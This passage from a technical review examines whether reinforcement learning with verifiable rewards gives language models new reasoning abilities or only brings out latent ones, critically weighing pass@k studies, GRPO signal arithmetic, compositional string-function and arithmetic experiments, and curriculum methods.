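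This can happen even if the success rate on B stays above zero. If it fell to 0.1%, B's pass@256 would drop from 92% to 23%, and B would appear lost in most tests with 256 attempts. A thousand attempts would still have a 63% chance of solving it.

GRPO often fails to raise the success rate on problems like B, even though it strongly reinforces rare successes. Zhou (2026) explains why in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. At a success rate of 1%, 92.3% of groups of eight answers contain no success, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce in them. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and make the model's answers more uniform. The rare solution can disappear before training has sampled it often enough to strengthen it. If the success rate stayed at 1%, a run that visited the problem 20 times would still have a one-in-five chance of never sampling a success.

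To test this account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and looked at problems that the base model solved on fewer than 10% of attempts but often solved at least once in 256. After training, pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points. For any problem that the base model had failed eight times in a row, Zhou then replaced GRPO with a rule that kept the model close to its original behaviour. With this change, pass@256 on the rarely solved problems hardly changed. On a general olympiad test, pass@256 reached 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

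The arithmetic behind Zhou's account is sound, but the measurements need careful interpretation. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so they aren't an independent replication. The tables also list 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but 201 lost problems overall, so the two figures can't both be simple counts.

A model may also stop using a solution that it could still carry out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied this with the number game Countdown, because a program can list every solution. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player can begin with 4 × 7 and continue + 5 − 9, or begin with 4 × 9 and continue − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. Its pass@256 rose from 22.8% to 59.6% in the first 50 steps, partly because the model learned the required format, and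 then fell to 38.5% by step 275.

Zhou and Li then supplied the first number and operation of solutions that the final model rarely used. Without this help, the model completed such solutions 1.8% of the time. With it, the model completed them 21.2% of the time, up from 11.3% with the same help earlier in training. The model had become better at finishing these solutions even as it started them less often. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 back into the final model recovered part of the lost variety without lowering pass@1. So pass@256 can fall because the model begins its answers differently, even when its arithmetic skill is intact.

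### Checks on the base model's reasoning

A model given a thousand attempts at a problem has many chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one sound chain of thought. The RL model also solved 25, 23 of them with at least one sound chain of thought.

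Yue and colleagues first removed AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B occasionally got right without any reasoning, since those were easy to guess. That left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven hard problems among these. Yue and colleagues couldn't decide whether its reasoning was sound for one of them, and found sound reasoning for five of the other six. The RL model solved six hard problems, with sound reasoning for four.

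Their standard may have been lenient. One of the two base-model answers they print as correct is to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation but uses 1,924 as the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900, which is 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 437 + 2 × 234, which is 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the model arrives at the correct answer, 73. Whether the base model "can solve" this problem depends on whether we require correct arithmetic as well as a sound method.

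Yue and colleagues also asked whether the RL model's answers would look unusual to the base model. They measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of two AIME problems from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL version. The RL version's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the most predictable of the base model's own answers. The researchers concluded that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

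Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity, as an average over tokens, can hide the step that matters. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens depends on one unusual idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 1.4%, yet the base model would need about a million attempts to produce it. Low perplexity therefore shows that the RL model's writing is typical of the base model, but not that the base model would find the same solution.

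The comparison with distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. Liu and colleagues' RL version of the same base model did not. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. However, DeepSeek's distillation was also on a far larger scale than Liu and colleagues' short RL run.

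### Counting only correct reasoning

The most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues came from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that lucky answers inflate the base model's score at large k. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct.

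One of their examples is an AIME problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals meet, but still got the correct answer, 480. Ordinary pass@k would count this problem as solved.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, using up to 1,024 attempts. Reading every answer by hand would have taken too long, so they used a small DeepSeek reasoning model to check each chain of thought three times. They reported results for answers that passed at least one check, most checks or all three.

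The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and the AMC, an easier competition, the base model could reason correctly given enough attempts, so RL made little difference at large k. RL didn't help on Minerva either. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the RL training problems all had whole-number answers and included no physics.

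The AIME result is evidence for new ability, since the RL model produced sound solutions that the base model did not produce in 1,024 attempts. The strength of this evidence depends on the judge, which was instructed to look for missing steps as well as mistakes. This could penalise a base model that finds the right method but explains it briefly. Checking three times reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Wen and colleagues inspected many of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with them. They also acknowledge that their training results could instead mean that RL teaches a model to write reasoning that this judge accepts.

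Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of answers with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that incorrect reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

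incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

Suppose 20% of answers reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and incorrect reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.44. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +1.46 and incorrect reasoning −0.36, so GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

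This argument supports the latent-ability explanation at least as well as it supports new ability, because it shows that correct reasoning becomes more common if the model already produces some. If p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to receive the positive advantage. The improvement can also be incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of its training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical one of these questions, about 30% of the correct answers still contained faulty reasoning after 400 steps.

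Programming problems avoid much of this difficulty, because a faulty program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia trained from it using RL. On most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, the RL model still solved more problems when both models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Skywork-OR1, another RL model trained from the same starting model, also kept a lead over it, which came from the medium and hard problems.

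So RL can extend what its starting model solves. These results conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, who found crossing curves for other programming models, possibly because the training recipes differed. But the starting model here had already been through heavy SFT, and Wen and colleagues didn't test the base model before SFT. The extra problems solved after RL could reflect new ability, or programming ability that SFT had weakened and RL restored. In mathematics, a Skywork model trained by RL from the same distilled model showed no clear lead over it at large k, even when only correct reasoning counted.

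### Updates that cannot raise pass@256

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls, but deny that the fall shows a lack of new ability. Their argument starts from the slope of the pass@k formula, which gives the benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p:

slope = k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

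For k = 256, the slope is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and about 0.0005 when p is 5%. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1/8, the slope is below one trillionth, and the model is already practically certain to solve the problem in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and may make the model's answers to other problems less varied. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

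A problem solved once in eight attempts may have a true success rate far below 1/8. A problem with a 1% success rate will produce at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and reinforcing that success could raise pass@256 a great deal. Chen and colleagues allow for this with a Bayesian estimate that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. By that estimate, 97% of the possible benefit still lies in problems with no success in eight attempts.

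They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the whole set. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16% of the training at first and 64% by the end. Over the last three-quarters of the training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench barely rose, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

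Some problems could become solvable even as the total number solved falls. Chen and colleagues looked for such problems on the same two tests and the AIME 2025. The base model had failed 265 of the 976 problems in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the RL model solved 70 of those 265 at least once. By epoch 20, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

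Chance affects the counts of both gains and losses. A model that solves a problem 0.4% of the time will often fail every attempt in one set of 256 and succeed once or twice in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. If chance were the only cause, gains and losses would be about equal. There were four times as many losses as gains, so the overall loss is real.

The evidence for gains is weaker. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 21 were solved in only one attempt. If a problem's success rate stays the same and two sets of attempts produce c successes between them, the chance that all c are in the second set is roughly (1/2)^c. For five successes this is about 3%, and only three of the 38 problems had five or more. With several hundred problems in the test, chance could have produced some of those three as well. The study gives good reason not to treat a falling total as proof that nothing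 was gained, but it identifies very few problems that RL clearly made solvable.

### Training only on hard problems

Chen and colleagues also tested the overtraining account more directly. They trained separate copies of the model, each learning only from problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. The copy that learned only from problems with no successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on two hard benchmarks. Copies trained on problems solved more often tended to lose more.

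Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. Chen and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer a negative reward, even in those groups. The model in this experiment never received a reward for a correct solution, so training only pushed it away from wrong answers it had just given. That could raise pass@256 by making the model try more varied approaches, without teaching it any new method. Sampling the base model more randomly would be a useful comparison, because it also adds variety.

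They built a practical method on the same idea. It gives the most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those the model solves at least half the time. The method raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%. On MATH500 and Minerva, pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. The method mostly prevented losses in pass@256, and the evidence that it extended the range of problems the model can solve is limited to that small exam.

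Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, reached a similar conclusion about hard problems and offered primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned first, as a reason RL makes so little progress on them. They showed the effect in a small image classifier first trained on data where some classes were much more common than others. RL on the common classes then reduced the range of images it could classify correctly within several attempts. RL on the rare classes increased that range at first, but the classifier gradually forgot the common ones.

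For language models, they sorted problems from the MATH training set by how often a trained model solved them, leaving out those it never solved. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different subsets for 512 steps. The table shows pass@128, in percent.

| Problems used for RL | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
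| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, although it improved on the starting model by about one point or less. Longer training, up to 2,048 steps, lowered the overall score because the model forgot easier problems, but its pass@128 kept rising on problems the starting model never solved. Some rise is likely by chance, since those problems began at zero by definition. The copy trained on all problems would benefit from the same effect, yet it improved much less on them.

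Nguyen and colleagues describe these as problems that the base model could not solve, but their "base model" was instruction-tuned, so it had already been through alignment training. The original Qwen2.5-3B may have been able to solve some of them. The experiment shows that RL can help an instruct model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but without a test of the original model, we can't say whether that ability was new or restored.

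To explain the slow progress on hard problems, they examined how far RL moves a model from its starting point. If the parameters change only slightly, from θ₀ to θ, a straight-line approximation should predict the model's new outputs:

new output ≈ old output + (slope at θ₀) × (θ − θ₀)

They tested this on published models, using a measure that is zero when the approximation gives exactly the trained model's probabilities. The measure was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four RL models, but 12.7 for one SFT model and 17.9 for another. The RL models had apparently kept their starting models' internal features and adjusted how those features were used. This fits the latent-ability explanation, because a hard problem may need features that the starting model lacks and that RL apparently did not add. But the SFT models had learned from large sets of another model's reasoning, so the amount and source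 of the training data may explain much of the difference.

### Problems that base models fail

On popular tests, base models already solve nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts, which leaves RL little room to show new ability. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built the *MATH-Beyond* benchmark from high-school competition problems in two public collections, keeping only those that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The base models score close to zero by design, so any substantial score requires an ability they lack.

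*MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that several well-known RL models did poorly even with 1,024 attempts, including DeepScaleR-1.5B and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which came from the ProRL work on prolonged training. It reports better results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Those models differ from the older ones in pretraining and later fine-tuning as well as in RL, so their scores don't isolate what RL contributed.

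The benchmark is a harder test than Yue and colleagues' comparison. An RL model with 1.5 billion parameters has to solve problems that base models five times its size failed, so it could improve a lot over its own base model and still score near zero. Choosing problems that every model fails also tends to select ones with wrong reference answers or answers that the grading program parses incorrectly, because even correct solutions to those get marked wrong. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found several such pitfalls in standard answer-checking while building the benchmark. The low scores are good evidence that these particular RL models could do little that larger base models couldn't, but weaker evidence about what RL can do in general.

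### What success in many attempts can show

If a base model produces a sound solution within a few hundred attempts, RL was not needed to make that solution possible. For such problems, the large-k comparison is good evidence against new ability. The evidence weakens as k grows, because guessing becomes more likely to succeed. A model that can't solve a problem but can narrow the answer down to 50 possibilities, and picks among them at random, will hit the right one within 256 attempts 99% of the time.

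Success at large k also depends on someone else recognising the correct answer. A model with a success rate of 1% will produce two or three correct answers in 256 attempts, along with more than 250 wrong ones. A programmer with good tests can pick out the working program, but a student with no answer key can't tell which solution is correct, and the most common answer will usually be wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time can give that student an answer that is probably correct, which the 1% model can't do, even though both have a high pass@256. RL can therefore add substantial value even if the ability was already latent in the base model.

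A base model's repeated failure on a problem is also hard to interpret, because even 1,024 attempts can miss a rare success, and a long RL run can learn from much rarer ones. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run generated more than five million answers across all its questions. If a problem looks newly solvable after RL, the base model may therefore have already been able to solve it, but too rarely for the test to detect.

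Whether an ability counts as latent or new also depends on how many steps the task has. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete all five once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts give it only a 1% chance of success. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step, and RL made it reliable, but a pass@1,024 test of the whole problem would suggest that RL had added a new ability.

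## Training on skills the base model lacks

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base model learned in pretraining, and a model that fails a problem a thousand times might still solve it on a later attempt. To get around both problems, some researchers have run RL on invented tasks, or on small models whose entire training data they generated themselves. These experiments give the strongest evidence that RL can create new abilities. Others have run RL on ordinary models for longer or with more careful grading. Their results are closer to real practice but harder to interpret.

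### Combining invented string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 short functions that transform a string of letters. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess from the name what the function did.

One function, f, removes adjacent repeats, so f("balloon") is "balon". Another, g, adds a mirror image to the end of the string, so g(f("balloon")) is "balonnolab". Applying g first gives a different result. f(g("balloon")) is "balonolab", because f removes the double n that the mirror image creates. A problem with three functions might then delete the vowels, turning "balonnolab" into "blnnlb". To solve it, the model has to remember what each name means, work from the inside out and carry each result into the next step.

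The training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had two stages. In the first, the model saw the code of a single function and worked out its output for various strings. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, so it had to memorise what each function did. This is rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which a model imitates its own correct answers.

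In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on one and tested it on combinations from the other. The table shows the test accuracy of three copies of the model.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% | near 0% |
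| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | — |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions made the model more accurate on problems that combined more than two, using functions it had never practised combining. Supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of problem did not improve accuracy on these longer combinations.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the models on up to 1,024 attempts per problem. As the number of attempts increased, the model from the end of the first stage gradually caught up with the RL model on single functions and pairs, but fell further behind on longer combinations. With five functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024.

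They read the growing lead as clear evidence of a new skill, but RL could produce the same pattern by making very rare successes less rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts before RL and once in 500 afterwards. The RL model's lead is 0.2 percentage points with one attempt and 77 with 1,024, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

The models' mistakes suggest another possible explanation, that RL partly restored an ability SFT had suppressed. On problems with three functions, the model from the first stage ignored the combination more than half of the time, for example by working out one function and stopping. RL on pairs of functions eliminated this error, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly. The first stage had fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 answers that each dealt with one function, which may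 have taught it to stop after one. This explanation depends on whether the original Llama could already follow nested functions. Giving it nested functions along with their code would test this.

Another result suggests that RL taught a more general skill. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on both the string functions and basic puzzles from the number game Countdown. The model solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although neither run used Countdown puzzles. The model may have learned to carry an intermediate result into the next step of whatever task it was doing. But a copy trained with RL on pairs, without fine-tuning on Countdown, failed completely.

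### When RL teaches a model to combine skills

Training a model on separate skills rarely seems to be enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by RL on individual mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. Both findings agree with the string-function result, in which RL on single functions failed to teach models to combine them.

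Even combined problems may not be enough if the model has never seen a combination before. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The problems were in finite-field arithmetic, which uses a limited set of numbers. RL on chains of three to five problems worked well if the earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had learned the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

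Pretraining may explain the difference. Llama's pretraining data probably included many nested function calls in code, so RL on the string functions could have extended a pattern learned in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* similarly objects that, in a large pretrained model, it is hard to distinguish learning to combine skills from strengthening combinations that pretraining already supports.

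The model also needs the individual skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran the same RL on two fine-tuned models, only one of which had enough of these basic skills. That model improved more, and its pre-RL version had not caught up after 512 attempts, while the other model's pre-RL version caught up within 32.

Some longer combinations are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used RL to train models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers and found that they improved on puzzles with five and six. The models learned balanced calculations, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They remained weak on calculations with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). The shape of the calculation should have mattered less if RL had only taught the models to write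 longer answers.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to larger models by joining pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. The models trained on the original problems already solved many of the chains, so these gains are better evidence of improved reliability than of new ability.

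### Models pretrained from scratch

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated all of the data themselves, so they knew what the pretraining data contained. They trained a small model of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. A problem might give the total number of animals in a zoo and the number of elephants, and ask how many other animals there are.

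They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a test answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses could not raise the base model's score.

On problems with 2–10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which range of problems it trained on. The base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11–14 operations, some of which the base model could solve, raised pass@128 on that range. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved and which were not in this run's training data. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points.

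Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability when the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning that the model usually fails them but sometimes succeeds. They argue that this explains why studies disagree. Yue and colleagues tested subjects that pretraining had covered well, where pass@k had little room to rise, while the studies that found new abilities used tasks that pretraining had barely covered.

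The base model seems to break down on problems longer than those in its pretraining, beyond what a simple accumulation of errors would explain. If it got each operation right 72% of the time regardless of length, its pass@128 would be 99% with ten operations, 61% with fifteen and 16% with twenty, but its actual score was near zero across that upper range. RL may therefore have taught it to continue a familiar procedure for longer rather than to reason in a new way.

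In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model needs to know before RL. They pretrained models on problems of 2–20 operations set in one kind of story, such as stories about zoos, and added a varying share of two-operation problems set in another, such as stories about schools. They then ran RL on both kinds of story at every length. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

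So RL could extend a skill from two operations to twenty in an unfamiliar setting, but only after pretraining had taught the two-operation version. This required only 1% of the pretraining data, though if that share refers to tokens, it is still about 100 million tokens.

An unsigned *Reproduction logbook*, written for a challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, checked the released data and models. It upheld five of the paper's claims and rejected one, about the benefits of rewarding intermediate steps. The results above don't depend on the rejected claim.

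*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also pretrained a model from scratch, on a task where a program can check every step. The model learned to rewrite strings by replacing a group of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". RL rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. Harder problems took too many tokens to solve step by step, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

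On the two hardest of the five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Early in training, the model got better at the ordinary steps and made little use of shortcuts. It began to use shortcuts more after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 it was using multi-step shortcuts more often than ordinary steps.

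Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts improved the model faster at first and then stalled. It produced many shortcuts, but a large share broke the rules. The method trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that didn't prevent the success. GRPO also uses the failed answers, so it makes steps less likely if they appear more often in failures than in successes. This difference might help explain why rejection fine-tuning did so badly on the string functions.

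Pretraining mattered here too, because models developed the shortcuts only if their pretraining data contained long runs of consecutive reductions. A model that had seen just as many reductions, but in shorter runs, did not develop the shortcuts properly.

The researchers then tried Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first used SFT to teach it to remove one gate at a time. On circuits too long to simplify this way within the token limit, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved within 16 attempts 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. In seven of the nine circuits where the researchers tested it, the model also correctly applied one shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

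The token limit makes these results harder to interpret. Before RL, Qwen solved 39 of 40 circuits that were short enough to fit within the limit, so with more tokens it might also have solved some longer ones by working one gate at a time. RL clearly taught both models shortcuts they had almost never used, but the models may already have been able to solve the problems without them.

Neither of the models pretrained from scratch had any alignment training. Restoration of abilities lost in alignment training therefore can't explain their gains.

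### Prolonged training on ordinary models

In 2025, a team at Nvidia used prolonged reinforcement learning, which they called ProRL, to look for new abilities in an ordinary model. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

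Runs of this length can stall because training penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. As the model improves, the penalty grows until it cancels the benefit of further improvement. ProRL addressed this by occasionally replacing the reference copy with a recent version of the model and resetting the optimiser, the part of the training program that keeps a running record of past updates. The penalty then starts again from zero, so it still prevents sudden changes but lets the model move a long way over the whole run.

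The average score on the logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. On the puzzles about family relationships, accuracy was zero on most questions before training and perfect on most afterward. The team also reported tasks that the starting model never solved in any number of attempts but the trained model solved every time. Pass@k improved most where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at large k fell.

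The family puzzles are weaker evidence than they seem. Each answer is a single word, such as "aunt", so a model guessing among twenty words would be right 5% of the time. The starting model's accuracy of zero suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the required form. ProRL notes that the model struggled with both the format and the difficulty of the logic puzzles.

A better example is boxnet, which involves planning how robot arms should move boxes. Guessing a whole plan is much harder than guessing one word, and the training didn't include this task. The trained model showed an ability to solve it that the starting model lacked, although part of the improvement could come from learning to write plans in a valid format.

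ProRL's comparisons also begin with a distilled model, so they don't show what the original Qwen base model could do or whether distillation had weakened any of the abilities that RL improved. The gains did not extend to every subject, since the ProRL model did poorly on the hard mathematics problems in *MATH-Beyond*.

### Getting a signal when every attempt fails

Longer training helps only if some answers earn a reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn from the question:

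chance of a signal = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight answers, the chance of a signal is 57% if each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, 8% if each has a 1% chance, and 0.08% if each has a 0.01% chance.

In the earlier example of a five-step problem, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time, GRPO would get a signal about once in 12,500 visits to the problem. Starting with a one-step version would give a signal on more than half of the visits. Once training has raised the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve a two-step version 81% of the time and can move on to longer ones.

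Partial rewards provide a training signal without changing the problem. If one of eight answers gets two of the five steps right and the rest get none, a reward for each correct step makes GRPO reinforce that answer, even though it is wrong overall. Developers can also put hints in the prompt and shorten them as the model improves. If the prompt supplies the first four steps, the model has to find only the last one, and its chance of success is back to 10%.

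These methods show the model something about what works, whereas Chen and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers shows it only what to avoid.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested partial rewards on DELTA, a set of invented programming tasks. They looked for types of problem that a pretrained model never solved in a large number of attempts. In training, they first gave credit for partly working programs, then rewarded only complete solutions. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. A model is unlikely to guess a correct program by luck, so this is stronger evidence of new ability than success on tasks with one-word answers.

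Training on worked examples first can also help RL improve a model, though the examples may account for most of the gain. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trained models on combinations of four string functions. With RL alone, accuracy never reached 3%. SFT on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50%, using half as many training tokens as RL alone.

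Cai and colleagues combined problems sorted by difficulty with worked examples. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to reach a first correct answer. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these solutions, trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole cycle twice.

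In trials on five models, the method raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The table gives pass@256 for the base model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After curriculum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| MATH500 | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

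Chance can't explain the overall improvement. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 226 cases in which a model solved a test problem it had failed before, and their totals imply only 38 cases of the reverse. For one model, the count of unsolved problems doesn't match the published percentages, but without that model there are still 173 gains and 33 losses. But a newly solved problem may have been solvable before, because by Cai and colleagues' calculation, a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

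The low starting scores are a more serious concern. Qwen2.5-7B got 17.7% on MATH500 with one attempt, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got 0% on the 2024 AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 86%. A short limit on answer length could cause scores this low. If it did, the training may have raised scores partly by teaching the models to finish within the limit.

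The experiment also can't isolate RL's contribution, because the teacher's solutions came from outside the model. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with the starting model and with ordinary RL, but they also needed to compare it with a model fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions without RL.

### Whether a combination of known skills is new

Supporters of the latent-ability explanation can accept most of these results and still argue that RL only combined skills the models already had. Llama had learned every string function before RL began, and Zhang and colleagues' model could already add and subtract.

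The reply relies on a different definition of ability, as success on the whole task. Zhang and colleagues' base model almost never solved problems with 15–20 operations, so by that definition solving them is a new ability, or very close to one. If an ability is latent whenever the model has all of the component skills, the same result is evidence of latent ability. Yuan and colleagues choose a definition that favours calling the ability new, since they count a systematic combination of existing skills as a new skill if it solves problems the model could not solve before.

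Both definitions become unhelpful when taken too far. Every computer program is a combination of simple instructions, so a definition based on parts could count the ability to write almost any program as latent in a model that knows those instructions. A definition based on whole tasks could count adding twenty numbers as a new ability for a model that can reliably add only ten.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* takes a middle position, arguing that RL builds procedures from skills the base model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) similarly argues that RL may be able to teach a task the model never completes, because the model may already have the necessary skills separately. This view is more useful than labeling abilities "new" or "restored" because it predicts that RL will fail when a necessary skill is missing.

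RL can produce abilities that are new as whole tasks, but experiments give little sign that it can supply basic skills that earlier training left out. RL on string functions did not improve performance on Countdown in a model that lacked the basic Countdown skills. RL also failed to transfer arithmetic to a kind of story that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where a problem required a different kind of strategy.

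### The mathematical proofs of 2026

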